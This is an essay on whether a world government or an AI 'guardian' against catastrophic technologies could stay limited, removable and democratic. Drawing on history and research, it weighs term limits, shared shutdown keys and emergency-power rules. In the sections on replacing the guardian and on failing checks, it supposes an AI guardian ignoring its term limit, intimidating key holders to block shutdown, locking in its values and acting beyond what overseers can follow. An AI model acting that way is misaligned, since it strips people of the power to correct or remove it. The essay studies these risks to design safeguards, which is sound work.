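Some philosophers accept the danger but still think the world needs a common government. In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, Tanyi says Luis Cabrera and Torbjörn Tännsjö hold that only a world state could deal adequately with climate change, global injustice and the threat of nuclear war. In his 2004 book, Cabrera argues from the principle that people owe justice to everyone, whatever their nationality. This may be a good reason to want a world state, but it is not evidence that such a state would avoid becoming a despotism.

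Tännsjö (2019), in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, accepts Kant's point that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows may well hold for some subjects, and says a world government should leave those subjects alone. But he says Kant's argument is wrong about problems that separate states cannot solve because each hopes the others will bear the burden. This is a fair answer to the worry that a world government would be ineffective, but it does not address the worry that an effective one would be despotic.

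Tännsjö came to recommend a despotism. In 2008 he had hoped that a world government could grow gradually out of an elected assembly at the United Nations, but he later decided that climate change left too little time for this. He thought of a faster route in 2018, when the Security Council met at a country house in Sweden and it struck him that its members were ordinary people. He thought they could conspire, with their governments' tacit support, to seize power over the world's climate policy, and no country would have the right to secede.

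He expects this despotism to be unstable, because it would need legitimacy to persuade people to accept heavy burdens and would seek it by offering democracy. He relies on a model by the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which rulers' accountability "almost never contracts" once it has expanded. To show that a minority can bring about a revolution, he cites surveys in which 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians said they had joined the Arab Spring protests. Those countries are poor support for Goodin's model, because Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013 and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

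AI poses another problem for Tännsjö's plan. A government that depends on its people's cooperation has a reason to offer them a vote, but one with automated surveillance and police could do without much of that cooperation. The instability that was supposed to lead to democracy might then disappear.

In the abstract for a 2024 seminar, Tännsjö repeated that a despotic world government might save humanity. He listed terrorists with contagious viruses among the threats to humanity's existence, but said global heating was special because it comes with a timeline, which makes political action possible at some point. A black ball may come without such warning, so even if his route to world government worked for the climate, it might not produce a guardian before the first attack.

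Other writers would divide power instead of concentrating it. Thomas Pogge proposes that central institutions have the final say on some matters, with the means to enforce their decisions, while states keep the final say on others. According to Tanyi, Eva Erman argues that global democracy needs a world parliament and perhaps world courts, but not necessarily a world executive. An AI guardian would be almost the reverse of Erman's model, since monitoring and enforcement are executive functions.

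An elected assembly could make the rules, with the AI only carrying them out. This would meet Kant's formal test for a republic, which requires the lawmaker and the executive to be separate. But the assembly would have no force of its own to stop the AI from going beyond the rules.

Koenig-Archibugi offers the most systematic evidence that a world state could stay democratic. His proposed state would have the power to tax and to enforce its laws, but could share these powers with national governments. It would hold free and frequent elections and protect freedom of speech and association. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he describes training a machine-learning model on several decades of data from nearly 200 countries to predict whether a democracy would survive, based on features such as its economy, population and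 cultural diversity. When he gave the model the features of the world as a whole, it predicted that a democratic world state would have a rather high chance of remaining democratic, about the same as the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

This is useful evidence against the claim that the world is too diverse or too unequal for democracy. It is less useful against Fang's argument, because every country in the data had foreign neighbours and rivals, so the model has no data on democracies without them. The largest country in the data also has less than a fifth of the world's population, and no country has yet had a police force run by AI.

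Koenig-Archibugi rules out creating a world state by force, because resisters would include some of the nine nuclear powers and many of the world's 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries. He is more hopeful about creating one by consent. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and found majority support for a democratic world government in every country except the United States. Citizens may therefore want a world government even though Kant said their states did not, but Koenig-Archibugi concedes that many might change their minds after considering the details. People who support an elected world government also may not support one run by AI.

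Even if his model is right, an average chance of survival is less reassuring for a world democracy than for a national one. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Of fifty separate democracies with that risk, about 18 would probably survive, and they could shelter exiles from the others and help those countries recover. A single world democracy would have the same 37 per cent chance, but if it failed, no other democracy would exist to shelter its exiles or help it recover.

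## What if a global guardian could not be left or replaced?

People have escaped bad governments mainly by moving abroad, protesting until something changed, copying a better-run neighbour, relying on a foreign army to overthrow the regime, or waiting for the ruler to die. Moving abroad, copying a neighbour and foreign rescue all require another country, so a world authority could end them as soon as it took power. Protest would still be possible and human rulers would still die, but AI could make both matter much less. The result would be lock-in, in which nobody could change the regime or its values for a very long time. Anyone assessing P6 would then have to count the harm done by a bad guardian over centuries instead of decades.

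### Leaving and protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman named the first two ways "exit" and "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A parent who moves a child from a state school to a private one is using exit, in an example from Public Books' *Listen Closely*, while someone who complains or joins a demonstration is using voice. Hirschman thought exit tended to weaken voice, because people have little reason to risk trouble by speaking up if they can leave. On that reasoning alone, a world state might face more protest than a national one, since its unhappiest citizens would have to stay.

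East Germany is a good test of this idea. More than two and a half million people had left by August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. For the next 28 years few people could leave, but mass protest was rare. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands went. In Leipzig, crowds chanted "We're staying here" and demanded reform. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and the security forces did not shoot. The party's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

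Hirschman revised his theory in a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in East Germany some citizens fled while others protested, and together they brought down the regime. People who saw their friends and colleagues leaving could tell that the government was losing control. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, notes that the speed of the collapse surprised many specialists, who had not recognized how unstable the regime was.

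The protesters had a lot of outside help. Hungary opened its border, West Germany gave the refugees citizenship, and West German television had shown East Germans for years how people lived in the West. Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, although Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953. Under a world guardian, there would be no outside countries to help protesters.

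A mathematical model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach helps explain why protest is less effective when people cannot leave. In his model, leaders can prevent people from leaving by choosing better policies, and people with a voice get a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. Suppose life at home is worth 4 to a citizen and life abroad is worth 7, less 2 for the burden of moving. She gains 1 by leaving, so a government that wants to keep her must improve her life by at least 1. If she has nowhere else to go, the government need not offer her anything to make her stay, however bad her life becomes.

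Citizens who cannot leave can still strike, refuse to pay taxes or rebel, but a government with capable robots would have less to fear from such resistance.

### Why did totalitarian regimes end?

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime could last. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. Most of it served their attempt to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A regime that wanted only obedience could therefore be milder and still survive.

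In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the worst regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese life become more normal after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

Caplan argues that for a regime to outlive its founders, its new leaders must still believe in it. If it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling dangerously behind, but what they see abroad can destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and could shut out such influences. Technology could also help it choose loyal successors. In a passage quoted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to protect itself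 from sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by a careers charity, adds that lie detectors could expose dissidents and conspirators.

Caplan also thinks fear of catastrophe could bring such a government to power, since fascists and communists both claimed that a grave danger required great sacrifices. On Econlib in 2008, he urged people who want countries to unite against global threats to consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat".

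He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork and gives no formal derivation, but he says how the figure would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
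| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall for a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

If nearly all the danger comes from a world with one country, these figures imply that Caplan sees about a 20 per cent chance of such a world, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. However, the 25 per cent includes worlds in which a totalitarian state conquered everyone else, so it does not measure how often a freely chosen world government would turn totalitarian.

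80,000 Hours gives a lower figure, about 0.3 per cent for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology will make a permanent regime possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try to create one, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, not far from Caplan's 5. The two estimates cover slightly different events, since 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in a single large country.

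The 5 per cent chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. An AI guardian would already have overcome most of that resistance. If the technology existed and an attempt to seize the guardian had an even chance of success, the same calculation would give 12.5 per cent. The even chance is only illustrative, but the higher result shows how much the low estimate depends on a divided world.

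The history does not fit Caplan's theory perfectly. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, with a much richer and freer country on its border. Torigian's *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng came to power after Stalin and Mao. His book on those struggles stresses prestige, manipulation and coercion, which suggests that the reformers won for reasons other than their colleagues comparing systems and preferring reform. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan himself calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of another fanatic.

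These doubts weaken the claim that foreign examples reliably undermine dictatorships, but they don't make a world dictatorship look safer. If past reforms depended on luck, a single world regime would allow only one chance at a time for reform, whereas with many regimes, one might reform while others did not.

### How could AI make a regime permanent?

Even the most powerful dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. The Leipzig security forces might have done so if ordered to fire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an automated army and bureaucracy would remove this limit if the AI always obeyed the ruler.

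AI could also solve the problem of succession. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its working systems with new copies of it. Constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the words exactly, but each generation interprets them differently. A saved AI would also preserve a way of interpreting the words.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that this could work. Its argument has three main steps.

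1. Advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, in a form that could be applied to new situations. A regime could, for instance, keep a copy of a mind that held those values and consult it when a question arose.
2. Software can find and repair copying errors. Suppose that a computer keeps three copies of a file and corrects each digit by majority vote, and that a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in any one copy between checks. At least two copies must then go wrong for the error to survive, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. Storing copies in many places protects them from local disasters.
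3. AI systems that held those values could run the institution. They could watch one another for changes and restore any system that had drifted. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate opposition could then interrupt the institution, and one without rivals could suppress the opposition.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer. Their conclusion is about technical feasibility, and they assume that engineers can make an AI pursue the goals they choose.

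Copying today's AI exactly does not guarantee consistent behaviour. When Jensen and colleagues repeated their crisis questions, the models' answers varied. A guardian would also have to keep learning, because if it knew only the science of its founding year, it could miss the next black ball. But what it learned might change how it applied its values. Its builders could try to block any thinking that might lead to such a change, but they might also block the thinking it needed to recognize new dangers.

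So keeping the guardian's values fixed forever may be harder than the argument about storage suggests. But drift would not let people correct the guardian. Its values might change in a way nobody wanted, and people would have no more power over the new version than over the old one.

Lock-in can happen without a dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI systems that could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. Two frightened governments might willingly create such an enforcer, as they do in the story of Consensus-1. People might also use new technology to make their own or their children's beliefs permanent, and a regime could then last because nobody wanted to change it.

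### Does rivalry between states improve government?

Bostrom accepts that global governance could reduce useful competition and variety among states. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way.

Some historians argue that such experiments helped make Europe rich. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones stressed that Europe's many competing states limited what any one ruler could do. Portugal's king turned Christopher Columbus down, but Columbus could take his plan to Spain. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese court could continue them. Democracy also spread from country to country. 80,000 Hours cites a count in which no country was a democracy before 1849 and about half are now.

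Progress does not always need rival states. Woodblock printing and gunpowder both came from China under the Tang dynasty, a large unified empire. Rivalry in Europe also did terrible harm. The Thirty Years War alone killed several million people, and the competing powers conquered and enslaved people overseas.

Still, outside force has been the only way to end some regimes. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and Vietnam's army drove them from power in 1979. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that fascism was defeated by armies rather than by better arguments. A world authority would prevent wars like those fascist states started, but if it became fascist, no foreign army could defeat it.

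New weapons change this balance. The threat of foreign intervention becomes much less useful if a war to remove a tyrant would itself devastate civilization. Competition can also make governments worse, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects an AI race to reward the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety. The benefits a guardian would most need to preserve are variety and comparison, which do not require war.

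### Who could make the guardian step down?

A simple remedy is a fixed term, after which the guardian would have to give up power. National term limits depend on courts, parties, soldiers and voters to act against a leader who stays on, and the limits often fail anyway. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could run again. An AI guardian that controlled the police could ignore its term limit unless somebody else had the power to enforce it.

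A guardian's fixed term could end while the world was still vulnerable. Bostrom notes that a good defence can remove a vulnerability, but that the world stays vulnerable if no defence is possible. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a guardian that left after fifty years would leave every city as exposed as before. People would have a strong reason to extend its term, and so would a guardian that wanted to stay.

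Renewing the guardian's powers by vote would let people take the current danger into account. The powers should lapse unless voters renew them, so that the guardian could not keep them by preventing a vote. Its computers could require new digital keys after each election. But somebody independent would have to count the votes, issue the keys and stop the guardian from making its own. Opponents would also need to organize out of its sight, and the surveillance meant to stop plotters from doing that would stop opponents too.

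Goertzel's AI Nanny would hand over power within 200 years because its own goals required it to. This would be more dependable than a politician's promise if the machine reliably kept its original goals. But the same reliability would preserve any mistake its builders had made in specifying the handover. Nobody who had approved the plan would be alive to object, and the nanny would have spent up to two centuries controlling any force that could compel it to leave. It would also hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people.

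A federal system could keep some of the benefits of being able to leave. The guardian would ban only the most dangerous weapons, and regions would make their own laws on everything else. People could then leave a badly governed region and compare the results of different policies. This would help protect them from bad regional governments, but they could not leave the guardian itself. Einstein and Tännsjö both ruled out secession from their world governments, and a guardian against engineered pathogens would have a strong reason to do the same, because one unmonitored region could endanger the rest. If the guardian began to abolish regional freedoms, the regions could stop it only if they had kept their own forces.

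The remaining proposal is to let several parties share a shutdown switch. Suppose that seven institutions each hold a key and any four can turn the guardian off. The guardian could block a shutdown only by capturing or intimidating at least four of them. If each had a one-in-five chance of giving in, independently of the others, the guardian would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. But if a single method worked on either all seven or none, the chance would be 20 per cent again, and an authority that watched everyone would be well placed to find such a method. Lowering the number of keys needed would make the guardian easier to stop, but would also make it easier for attackers to switch off the world's protection.

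Keys would give their holders control over a guardian only if its machines responded to them. The holders would be safer if they also controlled things that the guardian could not replace, such as its electricity supply and chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on them before AI advances very rapidly. Nobody could impose such an agreement on a guardian that was already in charge.

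Institutions strong enough to shut down the guardian would also be strong enough to defy it, so it would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. This might be acceptable for Type-1 dangers. States could keep their armies and supply the police, while the guardian watched laboratories and screened orders for DNA. They could end the arrangement by withdrawing their police and cutting off the guardian's power supply. A guardian against Type-2a dangers would have to be able to disarm those states, and once disarmed, they could no longer force it to shut down.

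## Would a mandate to prevent catastrophe stay limited?

A guardian that nobody could remove would be less dangerous if it had only one narrow job. Bostrom argues only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the most serious disputes between states.

The rule for policing permits more than it seems to, because it sets no threshold of harm. Nearly everyone condemns burglary, so a guardian could pursue burglars without breaking the rule. Bostrom's suggestion that the High-tech Panopticon might pay for itself depends on its reducing ordinary crime. To limit the guardian to preventing catastrophes, its founders would have to add a second condition, that the act could help to devastate civilization, and give up most of those savings. The rule also gives little protection to people whom nearly everyone dislikes. Bostrom warns that universal surveillance could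 let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life.

Even a tighter rule could suffer from mission creep, in which a power spreads from its original purpose to others.

### Why would the mandate grow?

To stop an attack before it happens, the guardian has to control the steps that lead to it, and most of those steps are innocent. Nearly everyone condemns releasing a plague, but few condemn owning a machine that makes DNA or publishing a paper on viruses. Bostrom's more modest proposals already reach such activities by licensing amateur biologists, tracking equipment and asking funders to consider whether a line of research might make bioterrorism easier. In his easy nukes story, the authorities execute people for possessing glass. So the test of near-universal condemnation covers the attack but not the preparations, which would take up nearly all of the guardian's time.

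Police who have to prevent attacks also tend to use whatever laws they have. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004) recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US Attorney General John Ashcroft announced a campaign of preventive detention. He took Robert Kennedy as his model, who would supposedly have arrested a mobster for spitting on the sidewalk.

When a catastrophe could kill enough people, almost any measure to prevent it can look reasonable. An event at Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.2 billion people, so a measure that lowered its probability by one in a million would save 1,200 lives on average. An official who compared only expected deaths could therefore accept a measure that killed a thousand people, even if the reduction in risk was too small for anyone to detect. The guardian's founders could forbid some measures outright, such as torture or detention without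 a hearing. But officials would face the most pressure to break such a ban when a billion lives seemed to depend on breaking it.

Wars and epidemics usually come to a recognizable end, but people would still know how to make a black ball after decades of peace. Years without an attack would be weak evidence of whether the world still needed a guardian, just as eight decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack without a guardian were 1 per cent a year, ten years without an attack would be almost as likely under a useless guardian as under a perfect one.

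A list of the plots the guardian had stopped would be better evidence, but publishing the details might teach others how to carry them out. Bostrom cites an American precedent from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* published information about the hydrogen bomb even though the government had sued to stop it. The article's author, Howard Morland, thought letting a few experts put topics off-limits helped the weapons industry carry on as usual.

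Independent reviewers who can read classified files can solve part of this problem. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting millions of Americans' phone records. Officials replied that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped to disrupt 54 plots. A federal oversight board then read the classified files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation.

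Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a black ball appears. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle". Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This is a good reason to start early if the system's limits would survive a later panic.

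### How have constitutions limited emergency power?

The Roman Republic created the office of dictator for emergencies. At the Senate's request, a consul named one man to hold nearly complete power for at most six months to preserve the constitution. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the classic example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The system worked while other Romans could punish a dictator who stayed too long. It failed once generals commanded armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

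The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought no constitution could fully limit emergency power. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. He reasoned that no law can list every future danger, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules no longer apply, and that person holds the highest power. For a global guardian, the equivalent decision is whether a new technology is a black ball, and whoever makes it can extend the mandate to almost anything.

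Schmitt was right that somebody has to decide, but it doesn't have to be one person. A constitution can let one body declare an emergency, another use the powers and a third end it. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, distinguish two main arrangements. In the neo-Roman model, the executive receives broad powers and everyone expects normal government to return. In the legislative model, parliament monitors the executive's use of the powers, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend the powers. Rost reports their criticism that the neo-Roman model has weaker means of returning to normal government than of leaving it.

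In response to the 2001 attacks, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed that emergency powers should expire unless Congress renews them by increasingly large majorities. An article in The American Prospect sets out his figures, which he offers only as an illustration. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of both houses of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about six months, 88 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

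Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" suits a temporary crisis. Against a permanent danger such as easy nukes, it would let a fifth of the legislators end the world's protection. It might work better for additions to a guardian's mandate. If nearly everyone really condemned a weapon, a ban on it should win 80 per cent of the votes every time, so the escalator could help to enforce Bostrom's limit. But a minority could threaten to block a necessary ban to win concessions on something else.

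More national constitutions now limit how long emergencies can last, but the permitted reasons for declaring one have also multiplied. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a survey of these provisions, reports that just under 19 per cent of constitutions in 1979 set a time limit on emergencies and let the legislature decide on extensions. By 2017 the figure was 36 per cent. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, 7 per cent mentioned national disasters in 1950, compared with 38 per cent in 2017. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped their emergency provisions, and all but Austria later brought them back.

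### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent. These are relative increases, so if two democracies in a hundred would otherwise start to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would make it three and a half.

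The two researchers explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 cases of substantial democratic decline from a database based on the judgement of more than 3,000 country experts, and matched them with records of declared emergencies. They also controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases.

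The result is a correlation with several possible explanations. An emergency may give a ruler the tools to dismantle democracy, but a ruler who already wants to dismantle it may declare an emergency as a pretext. Unrest could also cause both the emergency and the decline of democracy. Statistical controls for wealth and inequality do not account for a ruler's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness but may also make it worse.

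In Turkey, the effects of emergency powers are hard to separate from a democratic decline that had already begun. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. The decrees made much of this possible, but Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup attempt.

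Governments often follow the legal rules when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. The study found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. It also found that unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in countries whose constitutions allow emergencies for more reasons. Extra safeguards did not always go with better compliance, since declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. One possible reason is that a government facing another veto has more to gain by ignoring the rules.

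Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments whose constitutions make it easy to declare an emergency do so more often over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Constitutional rules may therefore have the least effect when a government itself feels threatened. Limits on a guardian could likewise be weakest when it was defending its own position, which is when they would matter most.

Studies of formal emergency declarations also miss some abuses. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how, in Jammu and Kashmir, India's government combined emergency measures with repeated presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by accelerating state growth and corroding politics. If that is right, the guardian's permanent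 staff and machinery could be a greater danger than any emergency decree.

### Do governments give emergency powers back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government expands in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. This "ratchet" works because new agencies acquire staff and clients, courts set precedents and people get used to the change. For example, to help pay for the Second World War, the United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943, and it still does.

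Federal spending fell sharply after that war, from more than 40 per cent of the American economy in 1944 to about 11 per cent in 1948, close to its 1940 level of just under 10 per cent. This does not refute Higgs, who was more concerned with the range of things government could do than with its budget. Sweden is a more serious problem for his thesis because it stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. This suggests that governments also grow for other reasons, such as rising wealth and ageing populations. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea of a general ratchet in civil liberties because Americans' liberties have grown over the long run despite repeated wars.

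American surveillance after 2001 doesn't fully support either side. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. One section let police search a home and tell the owner later. As written, it applied to any crime. Federal courts counted 11,129 requests for such searches in the 2013 fiscal year, of which only 51 concerned terrorism. Another section let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that section as a basis for collecting phone records in bulk.

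Part of this system ended. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorized the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the practice the next month. The section on business records lapsed in 2020. But Congress repeatedly renewed a separate 2008 law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, including their messages to Americans. Even this partial change required a leak, a free press and judges whom the agencies obeyed, and it came nine years after the secret court's decision.

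A more recent case concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It allows him to "regulate" or "prohibit" certain imports but does not specifically mention tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). No president used it to impose tariffs until 2025, when Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He taxed imports from nearly every country, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

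On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the law authorizes no tariffs. The government had by then collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's summary of the case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, which caps them at 15 per cent and 150 days.

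The limit held, but only after a year, and the government quickly achieved part of what it wanted by other means. The justices ruled on what the president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether these emergencies were real, which leaves Schmitt's decision with the president. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 law are still in force. The oldest began with the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end an emergency over the president's objection, which is the opposite of Ackerman's scheme.

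### Why has the chemical weapons inspectorate stayed narrow?

Some international bodies do stay within their mandates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has enforced the treaty banning these weapons since 1997. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. Although they also visit ordinary chemical plants, they have not taken over regulation of the industry's pollution, worker safety or trade.

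The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon helps to explain this. It covers any toxic chemical, including one that nobody has yet invented, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount suit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for cleaning water but not for use in a bomb. Companies use lists of particular chemicals to determine what they must declare. The treaty can cover new weapons without giving the inspectors any authority over chemistry in general.

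The member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons control its budget and major decisions, and most professional staff may serve for only seven years. Companies helped to shape the inspection rules, which protect their trade secrets. The members expanded the mandate openly in 2018, when they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organization identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, after repeated attacks in Syria.

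But the inspectorate has stayed narrow partly because it is weak. It has no police or army. The treaty lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet its forces went on to use sarin and chlorine. A guardian against pandemics could not allow failures like that. It would need the power to prevent them, and with that power it would lack much of what has kept the inspectorate narrow.

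### Could builders fix an AI guardian's mandate?

An AI guardian might avoid some of these problems if its builders could make it unable to exceed its task. They could limit the task to a closed list of forbidden weapons. Outsiders could then easily check whether each arrest was for a weapon on the list, but the guardian would have to ignore any black ball discovered later. If the builders instead told it to prevent the devastation of civilization, it could respond to new dangers, but it would also decide what counted as a danger.

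Under a compromise based on the chemical weapons treaty, the guardian's rules could cover any technology that someone intends to use for mass killing, while a human assembly decided which materials and activities to restrict. Bostrom thinks the warning before an attack could be only hours or days, so the guardian would also need the power to impose a temporary ban, which would lapse after, say, thirty days unless the assembly confirmed it.

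This would work only if the assembly could judge the evidence and the guardian could not keep issuing slightly different bans. A rule against renewing the same restriction would require deciding when two restrictions are the same. The tariff case shows how hard it is to settle such questions in advance. The government's argument rested on the words "regulate" and "importation" in a law nearly fifty years old, and nine experienced judges disagreed about what those words allowed. A guardian's mandate might have to last much longer and cover technologies its drafters had never imagined.

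Rost describes three ways in which the limits on a superintelligent authority could erode even if it sincerely tried to do its job.

- Legislatures might keep giving it more work because it had done well. A guardian that stopped engineered plagues would be an obvious choice to stop natural ones, and each new grant of power could be democratic and sensible.
- In a crisis it might act beyond its mandate, and a grateful public might approve afterwards.
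- Problems overlap, so a guardian that saw connections between them could claim that one task required control of another.

Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to change, rules for crises written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundaries. A common rule in federal systems lets a higher authority act when lower ones cannot do the job effectively. That rule would not be enough to limit an AI guardian, because if the AI were better than people at nearly everything, the rule would justify handing it nearly everything. The guardian's founders could adopt a stricter rule that lets it act only if local failure would be catastrophic.

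### Would the checks fail together?

A central bank can be secretive and still be under control, because legislators can question its governors and eventually replace them. Checks of this kind depend on people being able to assess an authority's performance for themselves. Rost argues that they would stop being independent if the authority were far more capable than its overseers. Citizens could not follow its reasons, legislators could not evaluate its answers, and courts could not tell whether it had exceeded its powers.

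Adding another court or auditor would do little to stop abuses that are too complex for any person to recognize. If 5 per cent of the guardian's abuses are this complex, at least 5 per cent will get through, no matter how many human institutions look for them.

Rost considers the objection that the argument is circular. According to this objection, Rost judges the AI by standards from democratic theory, which assume that citizens can understand their rulers, so a ruler beyond human understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that applying the same standards to existing institutions gives varied results. This shows that not every authority fails them, but it does not fully answer the objection. Rost treats the gap in ability as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to control it, and at that point the checks fail almost by definition. Whether a real guardian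 would be so far beyond its overseers is an open question, and the paper is theoretical and offers no measurements that could settle it.

People can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. A short computer program can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found. An auditor could notice that a guardian has jailed a journalist or doubled its budget without understanding its whole strategy. A mandate that limits the guardian's visible actions would be easier to protect than one whose limits depend on the guardian's reasons.

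Abuse would be hard to identify when it looked like the guardian's legitimate work. If the guardian arrested a biologist for planning an attack that only the guardian could recognize, the court would have to trust it or let her go. Other AI systems could examine the evidence, and Rost suggests that several systems might check one another. But systems with similar training could make the same mistake, and people would still need a way to decide which system to believe when the systems disagreed.

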